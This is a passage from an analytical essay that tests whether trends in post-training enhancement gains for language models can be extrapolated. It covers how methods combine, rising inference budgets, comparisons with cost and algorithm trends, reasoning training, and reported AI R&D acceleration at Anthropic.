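If the tools' compute gains multiplied, their point gains would add up to 59.5 under a straight-line conversion. All three tools together gave 40.75, slightly less than the compiler alone. Lookup added 13.25 points by itself but only 0.75 on top of the compiler, an exponent of about 0.06. With 400 theorems, a difference that small could be chance, but the true exponent is probably low. Lifland and colleagues had guessed 0.2 and 0.3 for combinations of tools. The gains overlap here because the lookup tool and the compiler draw on the same Lean library, and the compiler's error messages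 already reveal most of what a lookup would find. Tools with less in common might combine better.

M concerns methods from different categories, and *Thomson* (2026) reports a result closer to that case. Its developers gave an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, further post-training, then applied the same method for using extra compute at answer time to both versions, at about four times the usual cost. The method added 6.1 points to the original model but only 2.0 to the further-trained one. Post-training alone had added 6.8 points. About a third of the smaller gain, the 6.1 points, remained when the two methods were combined, so M for this pair would be about 0.33, close to the bottom of the range that Lifland and colleagues considered.

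Combining methods can also lower performance, which the formula cannot represent because every gain in it is at least 1 and every exponent is at least 0. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five scaffolding components on two benchmarks, with models of several sizes from three families. In all six model-benchmark pairings that it compared, some smaller set of components did at least as well as the full set. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, adding anything to the best scaffold lowered its performance. Tool use accounted for 70% of the scaffolds' value, and planning had a negative effect.

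This weakens the trend less than it might seem, because total CEG is defined by the best workable combination and a sensible user would leave out the planning component. The same experiment also gives some support for treating the effects as separable. A model that adds up each component's average effect explained about 92% of the variation in scores and fitted better than a model with interactions between pairs. But some components that hurt on their own helped in particular combinations, so someone who tests components one at a time, or reads papers based on such tests, may discard something useful.

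A method can also add nothing because the system already does what the method is meant to do, or because the model doesn't use it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared ways of handling a record of a coding agent's work that has grown too long. Cutting old material from the record helped when space was limited. Another mechanism let the models retrieve what had been cut, but they rarely used it, and accuracy didn't improve. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, started with a reasoning model in a prepared setup that averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. None of 23 experiments, most of which changed the prompts, sampling settings or number of attempts, reliably improved on that average. The best score was 41, from telling the model to write code first, but two repeats of that change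 scored 38 and 34.

Multiplying separate gains has also overestimated the joint gain in pre-training, though this bears on post-training enhancements only by analogy. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* started with a small, modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and undid improvements to it one at a time. For four of these changes, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but the joint gain was 1.33. Measured against an older design, the LSTM, the joint gain was 7.9, while multiplication predicted 21.7. These results are probably one finding, because the LSTM comparison includes the same four changes and multiplication overestimates the gain by a factor of about 2.7 both times. The size of the overestimate also depends on the method of measurement, since the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across model sizes, and single training runs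 would put that four-change joint gain at 2.7.

It's also unclear whether the pre-training result implies that multiplying separate gains gives too high or too low a figure. These researchers removed parts from a finished system, whereas most papers on enhancements add a part to a bare one. They suggest that the parts of a modern system are made to fit together, so removing any one of them does disproportionate damage. If that is right, the same parts added one at a time to the old system would probably have looked less valuable than they were, and multiplying those gains would have given too low a figure. The overlap between Zhang and colleagues' tools has the opposite effect, making the figure too high. The pre-training result is good evidence that separate gains do not simply multiply, but it can't be used to set a value for M.

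The direct tests suggest that 0.6 is too high for methods that do similar jobs, and the one test across categories suggests the same. On composability alone, a slope of 0.6 or 0.8 looks easier to defend than 1. This judgement rests on only a few experiments, most of them on newer models and on methods outside the original table.

### More compute behind each answer

As researchers developed these methods, they also used more compute. Lifland and colleagues estimate that, on coding problems, Reflexion (March 2023) uses about 30 times the compute of a single answer, and LATS (October 2023) about 168 times. A line through their gains therefore reflects both better methods and more compute, so it overstates how fast results would have improved with compute held fixed.

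Their formula makes this worse because it adds up the gains but not the costs. If LATS produced each of the solutions that a fine-tuned judge chooses among, and the two costs (168 and 200 times that of one answer) multiplied, the combination would cost about 34,000 times as much as one answer, far above their limit of 100. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their composability estimates lead to a large overestimate of what people could gain on a constant budget.

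Part of a gain credited to a new method may come from a larger budget. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran LATS, Reflexion and another agent program on the coding benchmark HumanEval, alongside some simple alternatives. One alternative prompted the model for a solution, ran it on the example tests that came with the problem, and retried up to five times if it failed, with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best agent program, and LATS cost over 50 times as much as this alternative. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared a new agent program with such a simple baseline.

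This is a problem for the dates as well as the size of the gain. Programmers could have written a loop that retries failed code years before October 2023. If such a loop does as well as LATS, the trend counts an improvement that was available earlier as a gain from late 2023, which makes the line too steep. But Kapoor and colleagues add that the elaborate methods may prove useful on harder programming tasks than those in HumanEval.

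Results are similar for question answering. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compares methods at equal budgets and finds that majority voting over separate answers is highly competitive with Reflexion and with debate between copies of a model. Reflexion and debate often got worse as the budget grew. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that Reflexion loses to repeated sampling with the same budget in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Yet Lifland and colleagues assigned majority voting a gain of 1.5 and Reflexion a gain of 5. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics and by 6.6 on a general-knowledge test. Debate had no advantage over a vote among nine separate answers, which used the same budget.

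Not every gain disappears in this way. On HotpotQA, picking the best of 50 ReAct attempts raised the score only from 32% to 38%, while LATS reached 61% with the same number of attempts. LATS also explores more steps within each attempt, so the comparison isn't perfect, but some of the gain probably comes from the search. Lifland and colleagues also point out that a method has value if it can turn extra compute into performance when earlier methods could not. People have little reason to spend the compute before such a method exists.

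A forecast should treat the two sources of growth separately because one may continue without the other. Someone assessing a stolen model may want to include bigger budgets, since a determined thief could pay for them. But the step from 30 to 168 times the cost of an answer took seven months, and a user with a fixed cost limit cannot repeat it for long. Lifland and colleagues did not correct for this numerically. They expected it to be roughly offset by enhancements missing from their data, either because they had not found them or because nobody could express the gain in compute. They had no measurement of either effect.

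### The experiments they asked for

Lifland and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They listed the doubtful starting date, the gap between what the literature reports and what they wanted to measure, the uneven curve and the "hacky" choices in their table. They also wrote that "we do not want readers to take this number too seriously". Their main conclusion was that the existing data were insufficient and that somebody needed to run experiments.

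Lifland and colleagues had in mind a simple design in which researchers would keep one base model fixed and run it on a range of benchmarks with different combinations of enhancements, using code that was often already free to download. Researchers could also track performance directly instead of converting it into compute. Lifland and colleagues do not appear to have published any such experiments since.

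Other researchers have done parts of this work. *More Is Not Always Better* comes closest to what was described by testing all 32 subsets, but it covers only scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues' experiment covers three tools on one kind of task. Neither tracks how much a fixed model gains from successive years of enhancements, which a trend requires.

The number of combinations is an obstacle. The 19 methods in Lifland and colleagues' table give more than 500,000 possible subsets, though many would make no sense. Statistical designs can partly solve this by testing a well-chosen fraction of the subsets. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (October 2026) describes a planned test of a coding agent with five optional features, including a to-do list and the use of sub-agents. The plan is to run 16 of the 32 combinations, enough to estimate each feature's effect and the interaction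 between each pair. The earlier studies cited in the paper each varied one feature at a time. The paper also proposes that research groups agree on a shared agent program and baseline so that they can combine their results.

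## Whether a trend can extend to methods not yet invented

The third premise is that new methods will keep arriving at a similar pace and with gains of similar size. Even a complete set of experiments on combinations would not settle this, because researchers can test only methods that exist. Forecasters can look for indirect evidence by asking what kind of process produced the past gains, and how well trends from similar processes have held up in other fields.

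### Why the total could outlast each method

Total CEG doesn't depend on any particular method staying in use, because a better one can replace it in the combination. Someone who extends the trend in total CEG is predicting only that people will improve something, not necessarily chain-of-thought prompting again. Similarly, an insurer can forecast next year's claims without knowing who will make them.

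Lifland and colleagues' table gives a rough idea of how far one line of work can substitute for another. Without the jump that looks like an error, their formula (with M = 0.6) makes total CEG grow about 750-fold between May 2020 and October 2023. Verifiers account for about half of that growth in orders of magnitude. The first one, in October 2021, multiplied the total by 6, and the version trained on individual steps, in May 2023, multiplied it by more than 4. If neither had been invented, the formula would still give about 140-fold growth, because it discounts each category by rank and removing verifiers makes the other categories count for more. That is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since people without verifiers would probably have relied more on other methods.

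Davidson and colleagues also expect new methods to keep coming. Models could learn to use more tools and get more practice with them, and better models could write better fine-tuning data. They add that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, so methods that fail today may work later. Small versions of Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, struggled to learn to use them at all. This last reason applies to the newest models but not to a model whose weights are already public, because that model will not get any larger.

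### Why past methods are a poor sample of future ones

An insurer can forecast next year's claims because claims are numerous and next year's customers resemble this year's. The post-training enhancements of 2020 to 2023 are the ones people found first, and people tend to find easy ideas first, so they aren't a representative sample for forecasting those of 2027. If the easy ideas did come first, later methods should bring smaller gains or take more work to find. A discovery could also make new ideas available, as reasoning training arguably did in 2024, and past gains would then underestimate future ones.

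The record is too short to tell which effect is stronger. In order of date, the gains that Lifland and colleagues assigned are 2, 2, 4, 5 and 20 for scaffolding methods, and 20, 3, 1.5 and 5 for ways of choosing among solutions. The scaffolding gains rise, but so did the compute used for each answer. The gains from choosing among solutions show no clear trend. Lifland and colleagues expected diminishing returns but wrote that they were "not yet easy to observe".

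### One-time gains and lines that kept improving

It might be better to ask which kinds of method still have room to improve. Davidson and colleagues suspect that some, such as majority voting and best-of-n, are "one time gains". Best-of-n scores n candidate answers and submits the highest-scoring one. Both ideas are obvious, and there may be no much better way to choose among answers. Researchers have built on other methods. They extended chain-of-thought prompting by having the model plan the sub-problems first or ask itself follow-up questions. They moved from training verifiers on final answers to training them on each step. LATS improved on ReAct, although part of that improvement came from a larger budget.

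One-time gains are hard to tell apart from continuing lines of improvement, even in hindsight, so a forecaster can't easily leave the first out of the slope and extend only the second. Best-of-n, one of the two methods that seemed finished, works by scoring candidates, and the step-by-step verifier showed that people could keep improving the scoring. The continuing lines are also short. One successor shows that there was room for one more step, but it is little evidence about a third or fourth.

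Even a productive line of research may owe most of its progress to a few steps. AlphaCode, a 2022 system that solves programming problems, combined six enhancements. As its developers added them one after another to a one-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The fourth and fifth, which changed how the model learned from correct and incorrect solutions, added 5.6 points in total, and the effects of the other four roughly cancelled out. The first three had raised the rate by only 0.1 points, so someone who had seen only those would have had no reason to expect the gains from the next two.

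### What chance alone does to a forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all progress comes from rare discoveries, each worth a factor of ten in training compute, and that these arrive at random. Four came in the past three years. The average rate is then 4/3 a year, which gives an expected 2.7 discoveries in the next two years, or a gain of about 460 times. Suppose also that the forecaster somehow knows that this is the true rate and that it will not change. The number of discoveries, k, follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random arrivals:

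P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, with λ = 2 × 4/3 ≈ 2.7

| Discoveries in two years | Gain in training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7% |
| 1 | 10 times | 19% |
| 2 | 100 times | 25% |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 22% |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 15% |
| 5 | 100,000 times | 8% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 times | 3% |
| 7 or more | 10,000,000 times or more | 2% |

So the next two years could easily bring anything from no discoveries to six, even though the process has not changed and the forecaster has made no mistake. A real forecaster would be worse off, because they would have to estimate the rate from those same four discoveries, which give a standard 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.4 a year.

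The spread depends on the size of the steps. If each step is worth s orders of magnitude and the expected total is G orders, the standard deviation of the total is √(s × G). With tenfold jumps, that is √(1 × 2.7), or about 1.6 orders of magnitude. If the same average progress came from forty steps in three years, each worth a tenth of an order of magnitude, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, and the 95% range for two years would be 1.7 to 3.7 orders. The total is therefore predictable if it comes from many inventions and none is much bigger than the rest. In the enhancement record, two of the 19 methods account for half the growth, which is uncomfortably close to the case with big jumps.

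### How cost trends have held up

Trends in other technologies also depend on inventions nobody foresaw, and some have lasted for decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well past trends would have predicted later costs. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each technology, they started from every year the data allowed, estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast costs in the years that followed. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs.

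Their basic model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K, and the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, which adds the same error every year. Actual errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because unusually good or bad years tended to come in runs.

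This is fairly good evidence that technological trends can persist through changes in method. The forecasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, which would be surprising if the older data were out of date. Some trends did break, but the measured errors include those breaks, which were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. The results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies after looking at each full series, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped American nuclear power, for example, which became more expensive.

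The enhancement trend rests on far less data. It has only three yearly changes, of about 0.8, 1.7 and 0.7 orders of magnitude in the years to October 2021, 2022 and 2023, so the estimate of K is very poor. Farmer and Lafond could not use fewer than four changes in their tests, because with three the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, is infinite. Their model still gives a 95% interval if Student's t distribution is used to allow for the uncertainty in K. For the gain over two years, that interval is 2.2 orders of magnitude, plus or minus 4.4, which is too wide to be of any use. Removing the apparent error of July 2022, a single entry in the table, lowers the change for the year to October 2022 from 1.7 to 1.2 and narrows the interval to 1.9, plus or minus 1.5, which is still vague.

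The enhancement trend is also much steeper than the trend for any of the 53 technologies in the comparison. The fastest to improve was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year. The enhancement trend's tenfold gain each year is nearly three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Among the 53 technologies, faster improvement also tended to come with larger shocks.

A cost series also needs a unit that keeps its meaning. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was much the same in 1960 and 2010, but a television wasn't, and Farmer and Lafond call the search for stable units a ubiquitous problem. The CEG has the same problem as the television. Lifland and colleagues ask whether the unenhanced model used for comparison gets only more chips, or whether its developers may also adjust the training method as compute grows by several orders of magnitude. With chips alone, the CEG will probably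 become very large quite soon, because plain scaling stops working well. If adjustments are allowed, somebody has to decide which ones count. A rising CEG can therefore mean that enhancements are improving or that the baseline is getting worse, and Lifland and colleagues think this problem grows with the length of the forecast.

### How unevenly algorithms improve

An enhancement is usually an idea or a program, so algorithms may be a closer comparison than solar panels or chemicals. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the known ways of solving one problem exactly. The paper counts an advance when someone finds a method whose number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

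Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. For problems with a million data points, the median family improved by 15% a year. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of computer hardware with the "large, but infrequent" improvements in algorithms. They also warn against judging the whole field from a few cases. In 2010, advisers to the American president concluded that algorithms had improved faster than processors in many areas, but they cited data on only one kind of problem.

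One of the 113 families shows how badly a trend can fail. The task is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers reduced this to n², then to n log n, and in 1982 to n. For a list of a million numbers, the number of steps fell by 12 orders of magnitude in five years. Nobody can reduce it further, because any method has to read every number at least once. A trend line through the data from 1977 to 1982 would have looked steep and well supported, but its forecasts would have been wrong from 1983 onwards.

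Progress slowed across the field too. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families already known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may have reached their theoretical limit, that researchers may have already found the easy improvements, or that attention may have moved to approximate methods. They could not tell which explanation was right.

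The comparison with enhancements is imperfect. Sherry and Thompson studied exact methods and ignored improvements that only made one faster by a constant factor, which makes progress look more abrupt than users would have found it. Exact problems also have firm limits, and nobody has established such limits for prompting or scaffolding. Finally, total CEG pools several families of methods, which should make its growth smoother, whereas Sherry and Thompson looked at each family separately. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against extending the trend for a single category, such as tools or prompting, than against extending a broad total. The cost data give some support for extending a broad total, with a wide margin of error.

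### Research effort instead of time

A trend fitted against time leaves out the people and computers that produce the gains. In manufacturing, the alternative to a time trend is the experience curve, or Wright's law, in which cost falls as the total number of units ever produced rises. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from the two methods. Their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either.

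Progress that depends on cumulative effort is hard to distinguish from progress that depends on time. Suppose performance is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power b, and effort grows exponentially at rate g. Cumulative effort then also grows at rate g, so the logarithm of performance rises by b × g every year, which is a straight line against time even though performance depends only on effort. The two accounts give different forecasts only when the growth rate of effort changes.

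*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. It assumes that total research effort tripled each year. It also uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training tripled each year, meaning that reaching a given level of ability took a third as much compute as the year before. This estimate applies to post-training enhancements only by analogy. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives a return to research of 1, so a 1% rise in effort eventually goes with a 1% rise in efficiency.

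On this view, a trend can stay steady even as easy ideas run out, as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research. A steady past trend is therefore no evidence that new ideas are as easy to find as before.

In the simplest version of the model with a return of 1, efficiency is proportional to the total effort so far. If effort has been tripling every year, the next two years would go as follows.

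| Growth in effort from now on | Rise in efficiency over two years |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 times |
| Threefold a year, as before | 9 times |
| Tenfold a year | 48 times |

An effort-based forecast can therefore fall well below the time trend if money or chips run short, and well above it if AI systems add enough effort. There are signs that AI systems are adding effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic published a figure of about 4 times for one of its models. Both figures are self-reported. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a more direct measure from the programming of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which contributors completed very-high-effort pieces of code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later.

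AI assistance with research could compound, since better models speed up the research that produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it has been rising. Below 15%, AI assistance still speeds up research, but lasting acceleration also requires growth in staff or computing power.

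Post-training enhancements may be among the first things AI helps improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, and one of their examples is finding better ways to draw out what a model can already do. Testing a new prompt or scaffold takes hours, while testing a new pre-training design may take a large training run. They also explain why these early gains might not last. If a system's cost is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, making that one free only doubles the system's efficiency. Epoch AI adds in a July 2026 report that millions of automated researchers might still make slow progress if nobody can divide the work among them and combine the results.

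An effort-based forecast also needs data that forecasters mostly lack. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what companies spend on running AI models as researchers, and total staff numbers do not show how many people work on research. For a model with published weights, the relevant effort includes work by outsiders as well as companies, and some of the work by both groups will produce methods that suit only newer models.

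## Reasoning training as a test of the earlier trend

The newest method behind the enhancement trend dates from October 2023. Eleven months later, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which it probably made by giving reasoning training to an existing model, GPT-4o. Reasoning training is post-training done largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model learns to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. The table that Lifland, Becker and Campos compiled in early 2024 includes no matching method, so reasoning training tests the third premise on new data.

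### What the gain was worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, the set of very hard science questions, and that o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, they scored 50% and 95% respectively.

To express the improvement in training compute, Epoch AI collected the scores and training compute of models in OpenAI's GPT series and fitted a sigmoid to them. In its simplest form, such a curve is

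P(C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

where P is the score, C is pre-training compute, and a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. Epoch AI then read C′ off the curve at the reasoning model's score. For o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the CEG came to about 9.

Few other families had enough data for this. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok series had too few models for a good curve, and nobody had compute estimates for Gemini. Epoch AI could make a second estimate, for Anthropic's Claude models, only by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic had called it an "upgraded version" of the older model, which makes the assumption plausible. The estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

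Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also run with its long reasoning switched off, which allows a rough split of the gain between training and test-time compute, the computation spent while answering. The improvement with reasoning off measures the effect of training, and the further improvement from switching it on measures the effect of test-time compute. The two contributed about equally, so if the total gain is a factor of 10 and the two parts multiply, each is a factor of about √10, or 3.2. But even with long reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, so some of the apparent effect of training comes from extra compute at answer time. The total gain also tended to be higher with a larger reasoning budget.

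Epoch AI describes several parts of its method as "quite suspicious". It had to guess which model each reasoning model was built on, and some of the test questions may have leaked into the training data. The fitted curve also attributes all the improvement between successive GPT models to compute, although better pre-training methods account for some of it. This overstates the effect of compute and therefore understates the gain from reasoning. The estimated gain could also be too high. The method compares a point on the curve with the base model's actual compute, so if GPT-4o was already above the curve, its lead counts as part of the gain from reasoning.

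Gains are also harder to estimate when scores are near the ceiling. On the sigmoid above, going from 95% to 97% takes the same multiple of compute as going from 50% to 63%. A two-point error in o1's MATH score would therefore change the estimated gain as much as a 13-point error in the middle of the range.

### A tenfold gain and a trend of tenfold a year

At one order of magnitude a year, total CEG would have grown about 8-fold between October 2023 and o1's release. The lowest and highest slopes that Lifland, Becker and Campos thought defensible, 0.6 and 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, would have given 3.5-fold and 29-fold growth. Reasoning training alone, with a CEG of about 9, falls well within that range, and Epoch AI considered the gain similar to those from many earlier enhancements. Someone relying on the trend in late 2023 would have correctly expected a gain of about this size, which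 counts in the trend's favour.

The match between the gain from reasoning training and the earlier trend is weaker evidence than it appears. The trend is in total compute-equivalent gain (CEG), so the relevant figure is how much reasoning training added to existing methods. Reasoning training teaches a model to do unprompted what it would otherwise do with chain-of-thought prompting, so the two gains must overlap. With the composability of 0.5 used for chain-of-thought prompting, a gain of 10 in the largest category would have multiplied the total by only 3.2. Other methods from the same year would have added something, but nobody has recalculated the total to include them.

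The range of 1 to 100 is also too wide to rule out much. If reasoning training had been the only advance in a year and had combined fully with earlier methods, that range would be consistent with any slope from 0 to 2.

Even with an exact figure, we could infer little about the rate of invention. If tenfold discoveries arrive at random, seeing one in a year gives a 95% interval for the rate that runs from one discovery in 40 years to 5.6 a year. The choice of year can also bias the estimate, because discoveries will look frequent in a period that ends on the day of a major one.

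The trend also gave only a forecast for an undefined "average task", which could not predict where the gain would come. Reasoning training helped most with mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer.

### When training runs outgrow the definition

The first reasoning models probably stayed within the limits that Lifland, Becker and Campos had set for an enhancement, which were at most 10% of the original training cost and at most 100 times the original running cost. Epoch AI thinks it likely that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. With long reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text as it did without it, and 20 to 60 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 60 times, another doubling would have exceeded the limit on running costs.

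The 2024 definition of post-training enhancements limits training compute, and it soon excluded one of the clearest demonstrations of reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, twice the limit.

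Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a developer whose reasoning runs used 1% as much compute as pre-training would pass the 10% limit within about four to seven months and reach the same compute as pre-training within about seven to fourteen. Growth in reasoning training would then have to slow, because it would take up most of the compute budget.

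The cost of reasoning training changes what a forecast of enhancements is about, because the original worry was that outsiders could cheaply improve published or stolen models. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. If reasoning training for a model of that cost took the same share of the original training budget as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it would cost about $10 million. Few outsiders could pay that, and even fewer could pay for a run as large as the original pre-training.

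Outsiders can, however, produce a reasoning model with less compute. Once somebody has trained a good one, others can fine-tune a smaller model on its answers, as Boizard and colleagues did. Epoch AI points out that the usual way of counting training compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. If a forecaster also leaves it out, this fine-tuning counts as a low-compute enhancement. If the forecaster includes it, the total may be far over the limit. For someone assessing a published model, leaving it out seems more sensible, because what matters is how much compute an outsider needs. But the gain then depends on which teachers are available, and that can't be predicted from the outsider's own effort.

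### The break of 2024

Reasoning models also sped up progress among the newest systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to score models on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

A forecaster who missed this break would have greatly underestimated later scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. At 6 points a year, the best model two years later would have scored about 142, but Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162. The error of about 20 points is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

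Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the break is real. For each of four capability measures, it fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores and compares their predictions with later scores, mainly over the following six months. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the trend's exact shape. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

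It is also hard to say how much of the break is due to reasoning training itself, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and more compute per answer within the same few months. Comparing the two lines does not show how much each change contributed.

The break is hard to reconcile with a steady enhancement trend. If enhancements had already been adding an order of magnitude a year, another one of the usual size would have kept the newest models on their old line, but the line became more than twice as steep. Reasoning training may have been an unusually large advance, or one that produced further gains as developers put more compute into it. In either case, past enhancements were a poor guide to the next one. Another possibility is that many earlier gains never entered these scores, because developers don't routinely run each new model inside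 something like LATS, a compute-heavy search program from 2023. The ECI would then be a poor test of the enhancement trend, because it would have missed most of those gains.

### A second acceleration, at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR found signs of another break. After spending eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff, it concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

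The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

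It is also uncertain whether progress jumped once, sped up lastingly, or did both. Anthropic introduced a new family of models, Mythos, above its previous largest family, Opus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models, which METR included, rule this out. There could still have been both a jump and a lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data quite well.

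METR's explanation matters more for forecasting than the exact figure. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI doing part of the research, but thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, since METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

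### AI research or a late arrival

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR with a simpler explanation. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. The acceleration of 2024 was in OpenAI's models, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI research assistants had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

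Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The slopes below come from straight lines between the first and last of a company's best models in each period.

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2025, without reasoning | 6 | September 2024 to April 2026, with reasoning | 16 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

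These figures are consistent with nostalgebraist's claim that the two companies sped up at different times, but they also rest on little data. Anthropic's later line ends at Claude Fable 5. If it ended twelve days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, the slope would be 16 instead of 22, and there would be hardly any acceleration.

The scores give less support to the idea that reasoning training simply arrived late at Anthropic. The company released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points higher than Anthropic's best model from four months earlier, about the same jump as from GPT-4o to the first o1 models. Anthropic's scores then rose by only about 9 points a year until September. So the method brought an initial jump in early 2025, but the faster improvement came later. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore requires Anthropic to have increased the *scale* of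 its reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This is plausible, but the public scores don't show how much compute went into reinforcement learning. The slow months of 2025 also make the later pace look more impressive by comparison, a problem that METR acknowledges.

METR's finding on compute may not settle the matter either, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR did see separate figures for the two, so it may have considered this possibility, but the relevant details are not public. METR's report, as quoted by dprkay, gives one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

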